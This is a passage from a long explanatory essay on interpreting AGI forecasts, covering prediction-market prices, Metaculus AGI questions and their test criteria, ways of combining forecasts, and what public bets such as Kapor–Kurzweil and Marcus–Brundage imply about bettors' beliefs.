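No one can yet measure the bias on AGI contracts themselves. The 2025 contract settled as NO, but a handful of contracts that all depend on the same few companies would be a poor sample even after they had settled.

### Two deadlines, one wording

Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement, at 15 cents before 2027 and 26 cents before 2028, imply a hazard of 13% for 2027 (the chance of an announcement that year if none came earlier). That figure is less reliable than either price. If the true probabilities were 13% and 28%, each two points from the price, the hazard would be 17%. If they were 17% and 24%, it would be 8%. Two-cent errors are ordinary in these markets, so a range of 8–17% describes the evidence better than 13%.

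If two contracts have identical wording except for the deadline, the later one can never be worth less than the earlier one, because an announcement before 2027 is also an announcement before 2028. Traders have a reason to keep the prices in that order. If the later contract were cheaper, they could buy YES on it and NO on the earlier one for less than a dollar in total, and at least one of the two would pay a dollar.

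Nothing similar connects contracts with different wording, so combining their prices doesn't give a hazard. For example, applying the same arithmetic to the 26% for an OpenAI announcement before 2028 and the 64% for an announcement by any company before 2029 gives 38 points out of 74, or 51%, for 2028. That is about four times the rate that the OpenAI contracts imply. Most of the difference comes from adding every other company to the event, and some of it from comparing an April price with a June one.

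### Reading a move after a declaration

The price of a contract with a deadline should fall as time passes without the event, so a flat price can reflect a change of opinion. Suppose the probability was 13% on 1 January 2026, the middle of the 11–15% range that The Information gave for the two exchanges, and the hazard was constant. With no announcement by 11 June, the price should have fallen to about 7.5 cents, but it was still between 12 and 13 cents.

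Traders may have come to believe an announcement was more likely, which would raise the implied chance from 1.2% to about 2% a month. They may have expected it late in the year all along. Or they may not have bothered to correct the price, although time value explains only about two of the five missing points.

Huang's March claim that AGI had been achieved had no visible lasting effect on these prices. Kalshi's contract stood at 15 cents on 3 April and Polymarket's at 14 in mid-May, both within the range from before he spoke. This makes sense, because Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI and neither contract pays out on his opinion. These readings are monthly, though, so they could miss a jump that faded within days.

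Brockman's September remarks make the price harder to interpret because he does hold office at OpenAI. Any Polymarket price after 3 September combines the chance that the judges accept what he said with the chance of a clearer announcement by December. If traders put those chances at 10% and 20% and treated them as independent, YES would be worth 28 cents (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). A rise from 12 cents to 28 would look like a large increase in belief in AGI, though more than half of it could come from the dispute over wording. The June prices predate his remarks, so they are no guide to the odds in October.

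To measure how a statement affected the price, a reader needs the offers to buy and sell from just before and just after it, and needs to know roughly how much money changed hands. If two accounts supply the offers on a contract, a move from 12 to 13 cents may reflect only a ten-dollar purchase.

### When winning is worth little

AI Impacts notes that many people believe human-level AI might cause human extinction. A trader who expects that outcome gains nothing from owning YES shares when it happens. A trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich still gains from the shares, but less, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then than it does now.

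Let w be the average worth of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Buying YES at price c gains 1 − c in the first case and loses c in the second, so the trader breaks even when p × w × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c. In terms of odds, this becomes

c / (1 − c) = w × p / (1 − p).

The odds implied by the price are the trader's own odds multiplied by w, the average value of a dollar if AGI arrives relative to its value if it doesn't. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7. If she thinks money would be useless in a third of the worlds with AGI, w is two thirds, the odds fall to 2 to 7, and she won't pay more than 22 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives. If she expects a dollar to be worth half as much on average, her limit is just under 18 cents. If every trader reasoned this way, the market would show about 18% even though they all believed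 the chance was 30%.

Some traders have the opposite motive. A translator who expects AGI to end her career might buy YES as insurance, because she would need the dollar more if that happened. Her w is therefore above 1. Nobody has measured w for the people who trade these contracts, and people with the lowest w probably don't trade them, since they can buy shares in AI companies instead or find a sceptic willing to pay them in advance.

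The size of the problem depends heavily on the event. If OpenAI announced AGI, a contract on the announcement would pay out within days or weeks, while banks and shops could still be running as usual, so w must be close to 1. Even if w were 0.9, a price of 12.5 cents would correspond to a belief of 13.7%, only about one percentage point higher. For a contract on AI that can do every human job by 2040, w could be much lower. If it were 0.5, a price of 50 cents would correspond to a belief of 67%.

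### Play-money prices

Manifold's traders risk only mana, so the return on bonds doesn't matter to them. They still give something up when they bet on distant questions, because mana tied up in a question about 2036 can't earn a quick profit on one about next week. Extinction would also make a trader's reputation worthless, just as it would make money worthless.

Play money doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one over a season of American football games and found them about equally accurate. But football's weekly results let good forecasters build up play-money wealth and influence, and AGI questions don't provide such regular results.

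In late 2025 the two kinds of market appeared to disagree. Assuming a constant hazard rate, Manifold's median date of 2036 (taken as the middle of that year) implied a 6.4% chance of AGI in 2026. The real-money exchanges put the chance of an announcement by OpenAI alone at roughly twice that.

Both figures could be right, because OpenAI can announce AGI without having it. The bias towards long shots would also raise the real-money price, and a more peaked distribution would lower Manifold's figure for 2026 further. The comparison therefore can't show whether real money makes people more accurate or more optimistic. Testing that would require the same question, with the same deadline, on both kinds of exchange. The number of traders also matters. In January 2024, AI Impacts found relatively few bettors on Manifold's questions about human-level AI.

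### From an announcement to AGI

After these corrections, the June price of Polymarket's contract supports a probability of about 10–14% that it would settle as YES. The lower half of that range is more plausible because of the long-shot bias, so 11% is a reasonable working figure. To convert this into the chance that OpenAI would actually have AGI by the end of 2026, a reader needs two probabilities that the market doesn't supply: how likely OpenAI is to announce AGI if it has it, and how likely it is to announce AGI if it doesn't.

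Suppose that OpenAI would announce real AGI by the deadline with a probability of 50%, and call x the chance that it has AGI by then. If the chance of an announcement without AGI is 8%, then 0.11 = 0.5x + 0.08(1 − x), which makes x about 7%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance that OpenAI announces AGI without having it | Implied chance that OpenAI has AGI by the end of 2026 |
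|---|---|
| 2% | 19% |
| 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.5% |

All three rows use the same market price. Raising that price from 11 to 13 cents would add four or five points to the probability in any row, while changing the assumption about how freely OpenAI uses the word shifts the probability by more than sixteen.

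## Reading crowd forecasts and combining sources

Most market prices on AGI reflect what traders expect a company to announce. On Metaculus, people forecast, for points instead of money, when a single AI system will pass a written list of tests. Readers of these forecasts don't have to guess how freely OpenAI uses the word AGI, but they do need to consider whether anyone will run the tests.

### From 1,800 curves to one date

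Metaculus combines its forecasters' probability curves into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and publishes the dates for 25% and 75% beside it. Suppose five forecasters are each certain of one date: 2027, 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2045. With equal weights, the median is 2030, and it stays there even if the last forecaster switches to 2100. If the first two reaffirm their forecasts this week and count double, the total weight is seven, and the cumulative weight passes half of that (3.5) at 2028. The published median then moves from 2030 to 2028, although no one has changed their forecast.

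Metaculus counts each person once, whatever their wealth or confidence, while in a market richer traders can move the price further and more confident traders can stake more. Forecasters also don't tie up any money, so a long wait doesn't distort their forecasts as it can distort a market price. But with no money at stake, they have less reason to research a distant question or keep an old forecast up to date.

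Prize money goes to questions that settle soon. Human entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The firm whose AI came fifth had made more than that since June by betting on Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced another contest, which awarded $10,000 based on forecasts standing on 17 January. Later updates counted only towards the site's leaderboards. Some of the 1,800 curves behind an AGI date are therefore probably years old, and recency weighting only partly corrects for that.

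### What the two AGI questions require

Metaculus has two main questions on AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened that August and sets four harder tests that at least some people can pass.

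| Test | Do 2026 systems meet it? | Has anyone run it? | Can anyone still run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak question** | | | |
| Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize | Disputed | Only shorter, easier versions | Not the prize, but an equivalent |
| 90% on Winograd problems (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
| 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Yes | Yes | Yes, with old papers |
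| All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Not shown | No known qualifying run | Yes |
| **General question** | | | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not shown | No known full test | Yes |
| Assembling a model Ferrari with a robot | Not shown | No known qualifying run | Yes |
| MMLU, an exam across academic subjects: 90% on average, 75% in every subject | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
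| APPS, a set of programming problems: 90% right at the first attempt | Probably | Rarely with the newest models | Yes |

One system has to pass all four tests in a list. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that only the Atari game was left on the weaker list. But according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd problems to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and passes by three different models don't satisfy the question. Newer models can surely pass the Winograd and SAT tests together, but Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the early version of the same question, also requires the system to explain its answers and report on its progress during the game, in order to exclude a bundle of separate programs. It also allows fewer than ten SAT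 papers in the training data, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet could hardly prove it had respected.

The Turing test is the hardest condition to judge. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the finals of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, had four rounds. In each round, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers last held the contest in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". The AGI question should still be resolvable because it only requires a test of the same type, though somebody has to organise one.

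The best evidence so far comes from an experiment with nearly 500 people, published in May 2026. Each judge chatted with a person and a program for five minutes, then picked which was the person. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a young, introverted character who spends a lot of time online. They picked it only 36% of the time when it had no character to play, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, which also mentions a replication with chats of up to 15 minutes. GPT-5 also passed a version of the test, according to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026).

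These results would satisfy someone who takes "Turing test" in the ordinary sense. They probably don't meet the Loebner standard, because the judges were students and paid volunteers who had only a few minutes to search for a weakness. Expert judges with 25 minutes can find a subject the program handles badly and keep asking about it.

The general question requires an even longer conversation. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, judges and participants can exchange text, images and audio for two hours, and the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions. But the robot may be the bigger obstacle. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, while the general question, which covers the full list of requirements,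 had a median of June 2033. The two questions drew different crowds and their Turing tests are not identical, but a gap of four years suggests that forecasters mainly expected something else on the list to take longer.

### When nobody runs the test

A system could have every ability on the list for years before the question settles. Suppose a model that could pass all four weak tests appears in January 2027, and that each year there is a 30% chance that someone runs a proper Loebner-style test and publishes the result. The chance that nobody has done so is 70% after one year and 49% after two, so the median wait for the evidence is about two years, until around the end of 2028.

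The recorded date may be earlier than the date the question settles. Under the early wording, it is the first day on which "the system" and "its capabilities" are publicly described. The judges could backdate the result to January 2027 if the company had described the relevant abilities then, but late 2028 would be the natural date if nobody knew about them until the test. The wording also accepts a "confident credible statement by its developers" in place of a demonstration, so the company could settle the question sooner by vouching for its own system. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

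Commercial models lengthen the delay because companies train them to be helpful assistants, not to pass for people. A trader on Manifold sold his shares in a similar market because someone would have to run the test and also produce a leading model that would pose as human, which he argued could delay the answer by years. That overstates the obstacle a little, since GPT-4.5 needed only instructions to pass convincingly as a person for five minutes. But whoever runs a full test will have to adapt the model for it, and no company earns much by doing so.

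### How the dates have moved

The weak question originally had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, so an article from 2020 or 2021 that cites Metaculus' AGI date may be citing the weak question. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), for example, gives 2036 for the "first AGI" and describes the weak question's four tests. The Decoder, an AI news site, followed the same question from early 2020 to July 2023, as the number of forecasters rose from about 20 to 747.

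| When Metaculus showed it | Median, weak question | Median, general question | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
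| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved 16 months later, even though AI systems' benchmark scores kept rising. There are at least five possible explanations for this shift, so it doesn't necessarily show that forecasters lost confidence in AI. The quartiles allow a fairly good test of one explanation, the passing of time.

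At the end of August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. With straight lines between these points, about 36% of the probability lay on dates that had passed by 26 July 2026. If no system had qualified by then, forecasters should have spread that 36% over the remaining dates. The new median is the point that splits the remaining 64% in half, which is where the old curve reached 68%, or about July 2029. (Curved lines between the points give May.)

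The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. The time that had passed without a result explains the whole delay, and would have justified almost another year. Either forecasters had become more optimistic about AI than they were in August 2025, or some had not updated old forecasts that still gave probability to dates in the past. In both cases, the later median isn't evidence that forecasters really lost confidence.

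Changes in who was forecasting could have contributed to the shift, since the number of forecasters rose from 1,674 to about 1,800. If everyone counted equally and every newcomer chose a date later than the new median, the median would have moved by about six months. Recency weighting gives newcomers more influence, so the largest possible shift is bigger, but it would be odd if they all chose such late dates.

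Forecasters may instead have read the rules more strictly or expected a delay in testing, and these explanations are harder to rule out. Mollick's tally drew attention to the Atari game and, unintentionally, to the requirement for a single system. Under either explanation, the weak question should have moved more than the general one, which has different tests. It did, as the general question's median shifted later by only three months. But the passing of time would have had the same effect, because forecasters had put much more probability on 2025 and 2026 in the weak question.

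The shift in autumn 2026 is easier to explain. Between late July and 26 October, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for general AI moved about two years earlier. Time passing without a result can only push a median later, and a new reading of one question's rules wouldn't move the other, so forecasters had most likely changed their minds about AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those months. On 26 October, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system had been announced by 23 September, about a month earlier. That makes sense only if some of them expected the question to be settled with a past date or hadn't updated their forecasts.

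Even the general list, which is harder, is only a proxy for AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's author deciding that the system that passes isn't really AGI. That market is tiny, though, and about one person's opinion.

### Putting the sources side by side

According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the AGI Timelines Dashboard charts median years from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi together and offers the data for download. The chart helps show which forecasts have moved. Combining them into a single year would be much less useful, because the Metaculus forecast depends on a list of tests, Manifold's on play-money traders' views of AGI, and Kalshi's on a company's announcement.

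The sources may also report different averages. Manifold's *AGI When?* showed an "expected" year of 2031 when its prices implied a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, which means the median was 2029 or earlier. One trader explained that the headline figure is a mean, calculated by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results. A small chance of a very late date can push the mean back by years, so part of the difference between this figure and a Metaculus median comes from comparing a mean with a median.

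A 2025 survey of AGI questions, first published on the blog Forecasting AI Futures and also kept by Longterm Wiki, combines the sources more carefully. Its author lists each question with its criteria and discusses how well the criteria match his idea of AGI. He considers Metaculus' robotics task unnecessary and expects markets on an OpenAI announcement to overstate the chance of real AGI. For 2025, those markets stood at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, while Manifold's market on AGI itself stood at 14%.

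He does arithmetic only within one set of Manifold questions, which is sound because they all define the event the same way. The probabilities were 14% before 2026 and 57% before 2029, so subtracting gives 43% for 2026 to 2028. He then gives his own forecast, a better than even chance of AGI between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. That forecast is pure judgement, and another reader of the same list could reasonably reach a different date.

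### Three forecasts, averaged and then sorted

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on whether anyone will be able to grade AGI predictions, compares three forecasts from 2026:

- Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 and doesn't define it.
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028 for an automated coder, a system that can take over the coding at an AI company.
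- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives 2050 for a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, on the condition that it arrives before 2100.

A naive average of the three years is 2035, a date that no forecaster on the list gave. Most people would read it as an even chance of AGI by 2035, but each forecast was for something else.

Sorting the forecasts by event puts one in each of three groups, so they can't be averaged yet. Benaich's date can't be combined with the others until he defines AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast is for a step on the way to AGI, and only the panel's defines AGI by a stated test. To combine these last two, a reader can estimate from each how likely the panel's event is by the end of 2035.

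The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that the event happens by 2039, if it happens this century. Assuming a constant hazard rate from the date of the survey, that implies about 18% by the end of 2035. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 gives a 15% chance by the end of 2035.

*Kokotajlo's answer, with a bridge.* His date says nothing about the panel's event until the reader adds two assumptions. Suppose there is a 75% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2033, and a 70% chance that, if it exists by then, a system meeting the panel's test is on sale by the end of 2035. Multiplying these gives about 53%. (This leaves out the chance that the coder arrives later and the rest follows at once.)

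Now both numbers refer to the same event and date, and their simple average is 34%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 0.18 and 1.11, and the square root of their product is 0.44, which corresponds to 31%. This method gives more influence to forecasts close to 0% or 100%, so it suits forecasters who have earned such confidence and works badly if one of them has entered 0.1% without much thought. The two methods differ here by three percentage points, while changing the 70% in the bridge to 40% would lower the simple average by eleven.

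Sorting therefore turns "AGI in 2035" into roughly a one in three chance of AGI by that year. It also shows where the disagreement lies. Either the panel would have to be wrong about the pace of AI, or the bridge would have to be wrong about how quickly general ability follows from coding, and a reader can look for evidence on either question.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging forecasts is useful only if each source adds some information of its own. Metaculus forecasters and Manifold traders read each other's platforms, and both read the laboratories' announcements. Some Manifold markets cite Metaculus explicitly. The description of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* includes the date Metaculus then forecast, 18 October 2025. The description of the market behind the large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page links to Metaculus for possible test criteria and includes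 a Metaculus median of July 2028. Manifold traders have also bet on whether the Metaculus forecast would move before 2030. If a dashboard plots both platforms, the two forecasts may therefore reflect the same opinion.

Markets that agree can mislead a reader in the same way as executives who repeat one another. Suppose she gives AGI by some date a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, then sees two markets at 30%, which implies odds about 1.7 times her own. If the markets drew on separate evidence, she could multiply her odds by 1.7 twice and get 42%. If traders in both markets were reacting to the same report, she should multiply only once, which gives 30%.

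In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent, and argue that a shift towards earlier dates in all three strengthens the signal. The methods are partly independent, since a model built on chip production uses data that most survey respondents have never examined. But researchers, forecasters and traders all watched the same AI systems improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

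Adding forecasters doesn't necessarily help either. Metaculus lets people enter bots in some contests, and an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Hindustan Times notes that such bots read the news much as people do and run on the same large language models as other AI products. A hundred bots might therefore add only a handful of separate opinions.

If several sources change their forecasts within days of one publication, a reader should count the shift once, look up the publication and decide how much it should change her own forecast. In November 2026, for example, thezvi described in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many people re-evaluated their timelines after one report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. He thought many of them were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

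## Working out what a bet between two people implies

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners bet that AI would bring explosive economic growth. They win if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a summary of the agreed terms, they staked $60,000 in total, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against them.

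MacAskill's side of the bet gains $240,000 if explosive growth happens and loses $60,000 if it doesn't, so it profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. He could consider this a good bet while giving explosive growth only a 25% chance, so the stakes don't show that he expects it.

### What the stakes show

Suppose a bettor risks a to win b, and thinks he will win with probability p. On average he gains p × b and loses (1 − p) × a. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average result, he should accept when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which works out as

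p ≥ a / (a + b).

Someone who risks 10 to win 1 needs at least a 10/11 (91%) chance of winning to break even on average. Their opponent, who risks 1 to win 10, needs at least a 1/11 (9%) chance.

The odds only set a bound on a bettor's probability, and the bettor's real opinion may be far from it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives both bettors' own probabilities of a crash, which bettors rarely publish. Remmelt thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus (a forum user, not the AI critic Gary Marcus) thought Remmelt's chance was about 4%. Any stakes between roughly 3 to 1 and 24 to 1 would have suited them both, so an outsider who saw only the stakes could not have worked out either opinion.

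Motives other than money loosen the bound. If a bettor risks a to win b, and the publicity is worth v to him whether he wins or loses, his chance of winning needs to be only (a − v) / (a + b). Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000, and who values the publicity at $5,000, should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 68%, instead of 91%.

The result of a bet also affects the bettors' reputations. Suppose winning improves a bettor's reputation by an amount worth R, and losing damages it by the same amount. Someone who stakes a to win b then needs at least a (a + R) / (a + b + 2R) chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. With R at $20,000, the favourite's minimum falls from 91% to 65%, while the opponent's rises from 9% to 35%. When reputation matters much more than the stakes, each side only needs to think it will probably win, whatever odds they agreed.

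### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. Each man named a charity in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), and the winner's charity will receive the $20,000 at stake. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

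*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the full rules, which make the test much harder to pass than one based on a five-minute chat. Three judges each spend two hours typing to the computer and two hours typing to each of three people. At least two judges have to decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the people. A three-person committee appoints the judges. Each bettor has one member on it, and those two members choose the third.

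The rules provide for a final session in 2029, which avoids the problem with Metaculus' AGI questions, where nobody has to run the test. But a session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many of them the computer has to pass, so the committee's choice could decide the bet. If a program has a 40% chance of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, it has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three, a 35% chance of passing at least two and a 6% chance of passing all three.

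The bet is still open. The best-known evidence for Kurzweil is GPT-4.5's success in the five-minute experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). But the judges were fairly easy to fool. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over the person 23% of the time. A judge with two hours should do better. Kurzweil himself has not accepted every claim that a machine passed. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly did so in 2014, he found it lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

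Forecasters favour Kurzweil. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing the bet's version of the test (*By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, Matthew_Barnett, 2020). A few months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. The Manifold question resolves to yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, which may explain part of the difference.

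If each man put up half the money, the formula gives a break-even chance of winning of 50%. However, Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* found that the foundation keeps half of the investment growth. If the money earns 4% a year, the pot grows at 2%, and $20,000 becomes about $34,100 after 27 years. Either man could have invested his own $10,000 for his charity and had $28,800 by then. To do better by betting, he needed more than an 84% chance of winning (28,800 divided by 34,100). Both may have been that sure, in opposite directions, but they were more likely paying for a public argument.

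### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In January 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him that a later system would do much better. Under the terms Caplan gives in *AI Bet!*, he will set an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan grades the papers. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one.

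Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and presumably gets it back with another $500 if he wins. At 4% annual interest, $500 grows to $633 over the six years, so he needed about a 63% chance of winning to break even. Without the advance payment, 50% would have been enough. By the same calculation, Caplan must have put Barnett's chance below 63%.

Within three months, GPT-4 retook the exam and scored 73 out of 100. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that this would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan suspected that his earlier post had entered the training data, so he tested it on an exam for a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 got the top score, according to his post *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

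Good results on two exams don't settle a bet that covers six. If the results are independent, Barnett would win only 66% of the time with a system that has an 80% chance of an A on each exam, and 97% of the time with one that has a 95% chance. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so Barnett is now a strong favourite. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement.

### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

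In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the outcome, which may take months.

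The panel will ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has tried it. One identical system doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten separate systems wouldn't qualify. The assessments below are judgement calls on the systems of autumn 2026.

| Task | Can AI do it in 2026? | What the judges have to decide |
|---|---|---|
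| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Probably, at least in part | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably | How far beyond the literal text it must go |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Possibly | How many must be free of errors |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Possibly | Which games to use, and how much extra software to allow |
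| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably, with access to case records | How persuasive is enough |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Possibly | How hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | Not shown | Whose taste counts |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, likewise | Not shown | Whose taste counts |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries, likewise | Disputed | What counts as paradigm-shifting, and how much people contributed |
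| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably | Which 20 papers to test |

The evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's progress on the ARC Prize Foundation's unfamiliar puzzle games favours Brundage, but commercial video games are longer and messier. On fiction, the forum post *Hurtling through 2026* had two AI models grade predictions for the year. They rated AI as clearly not yet able to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired example of the genre. This favours Marcus, but a verdict by two AI models on a related task is weak evidence about Pulitzer prizes.

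Three of the ten tasks require prize-level work, and these best fit Forrester's complaint that Marcus was asking for superintelligence. Even if AI can do the other seven, Brundage still needs at least one of these three. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of doing each of the seven and a 30% chance of doing each of the three. If all the tasks are independent, Brundage wins about 52% of the time. For him to reach 91%, the chance for each prize-level task would have to be about 73%. But the tasks are related, because a model that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay.

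At 10 to 1, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 91%. The bettors added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus' beliefs from them. The formula supports this, since accepting the bet shows only that Marcus put Brundage's chance below 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, though there were only 54 of them.

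Even the 91% is weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than it seems. Each man pledged to donate his full amount whoever wins, so the result determines only which charities get the money. If Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus' charity does three quarters as much good as a dollar to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $5,000 and winning gains him $500, which is still a ratio of 10 to 1. But if he also values the publicity at $2,000, the chance of winning he needs to justify the bet falls to 55%, because that $2,000 is now weighed against much smaller stakes.

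The two have also made the mathematics task easier since agreeing the bet, after an outside mathematician raised concerns. The AI now has to handle 20 proofs that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics. Two people can amend a bet like this whenever both consent, but when an exchange rewrites a rule, as Polymarket did in the Strategy case, the change applies to thousands of traders who never agreed to it.

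### Marcus' offers to Musk

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, June 2022) offered Musk a bet against his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk is not known to have accepted either offer. Few people would say that such a system existed at the end of 2025, so Marcus would very probably have won the second bet.

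Someone who refuses an even-money bet purely on its merits must put his chance of winning below 50%. But Musk had other reasons to ignore Marcus. Ten million dollars means little to someone with his fortune, arguing over the criteria takes time, and accepting would have given a critic attention. Suppose he would have accepted 10% of the time if he believed his forecast and 2% of the time if he didn't. His refusal is then 0.92 times as likely if he believed it as if he didn't (0.90 divided by 0.98), which would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that he was sincere from 50% to 48%.

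The offers reveal more about Marcus, because he publicly committed to a stake, an event and a date. But an offer is weaker evidence than an accepted bet when the person making it has good reason to expect no reply.

### Getting paid before the end of the world

Nobody could collect on a correct forecast of human extinction, so a prepaid bet gives the pessimist the money first. In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

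Let d be the chance of doom by the deadline and r the yearly return after inflation that Yudkowsky could earn on the $100. Over 13 years the money would grow to 100 × (1 + r)^13, and he has to repay $200 with probability 1 − d. He breaks even when the two are equal, so

d = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

At a real return of 1%, $100 grows to $114, and the break-even chance of doom is 43%. At 3%, it grows to $147, and the break-even chance falls to 27%. Caplan pointed out that at 5.5% he could double his money without betting, which makes the break-even chance zero.

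Caplan made a second bet in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. With only about three and a half years to run, interest matters much less:

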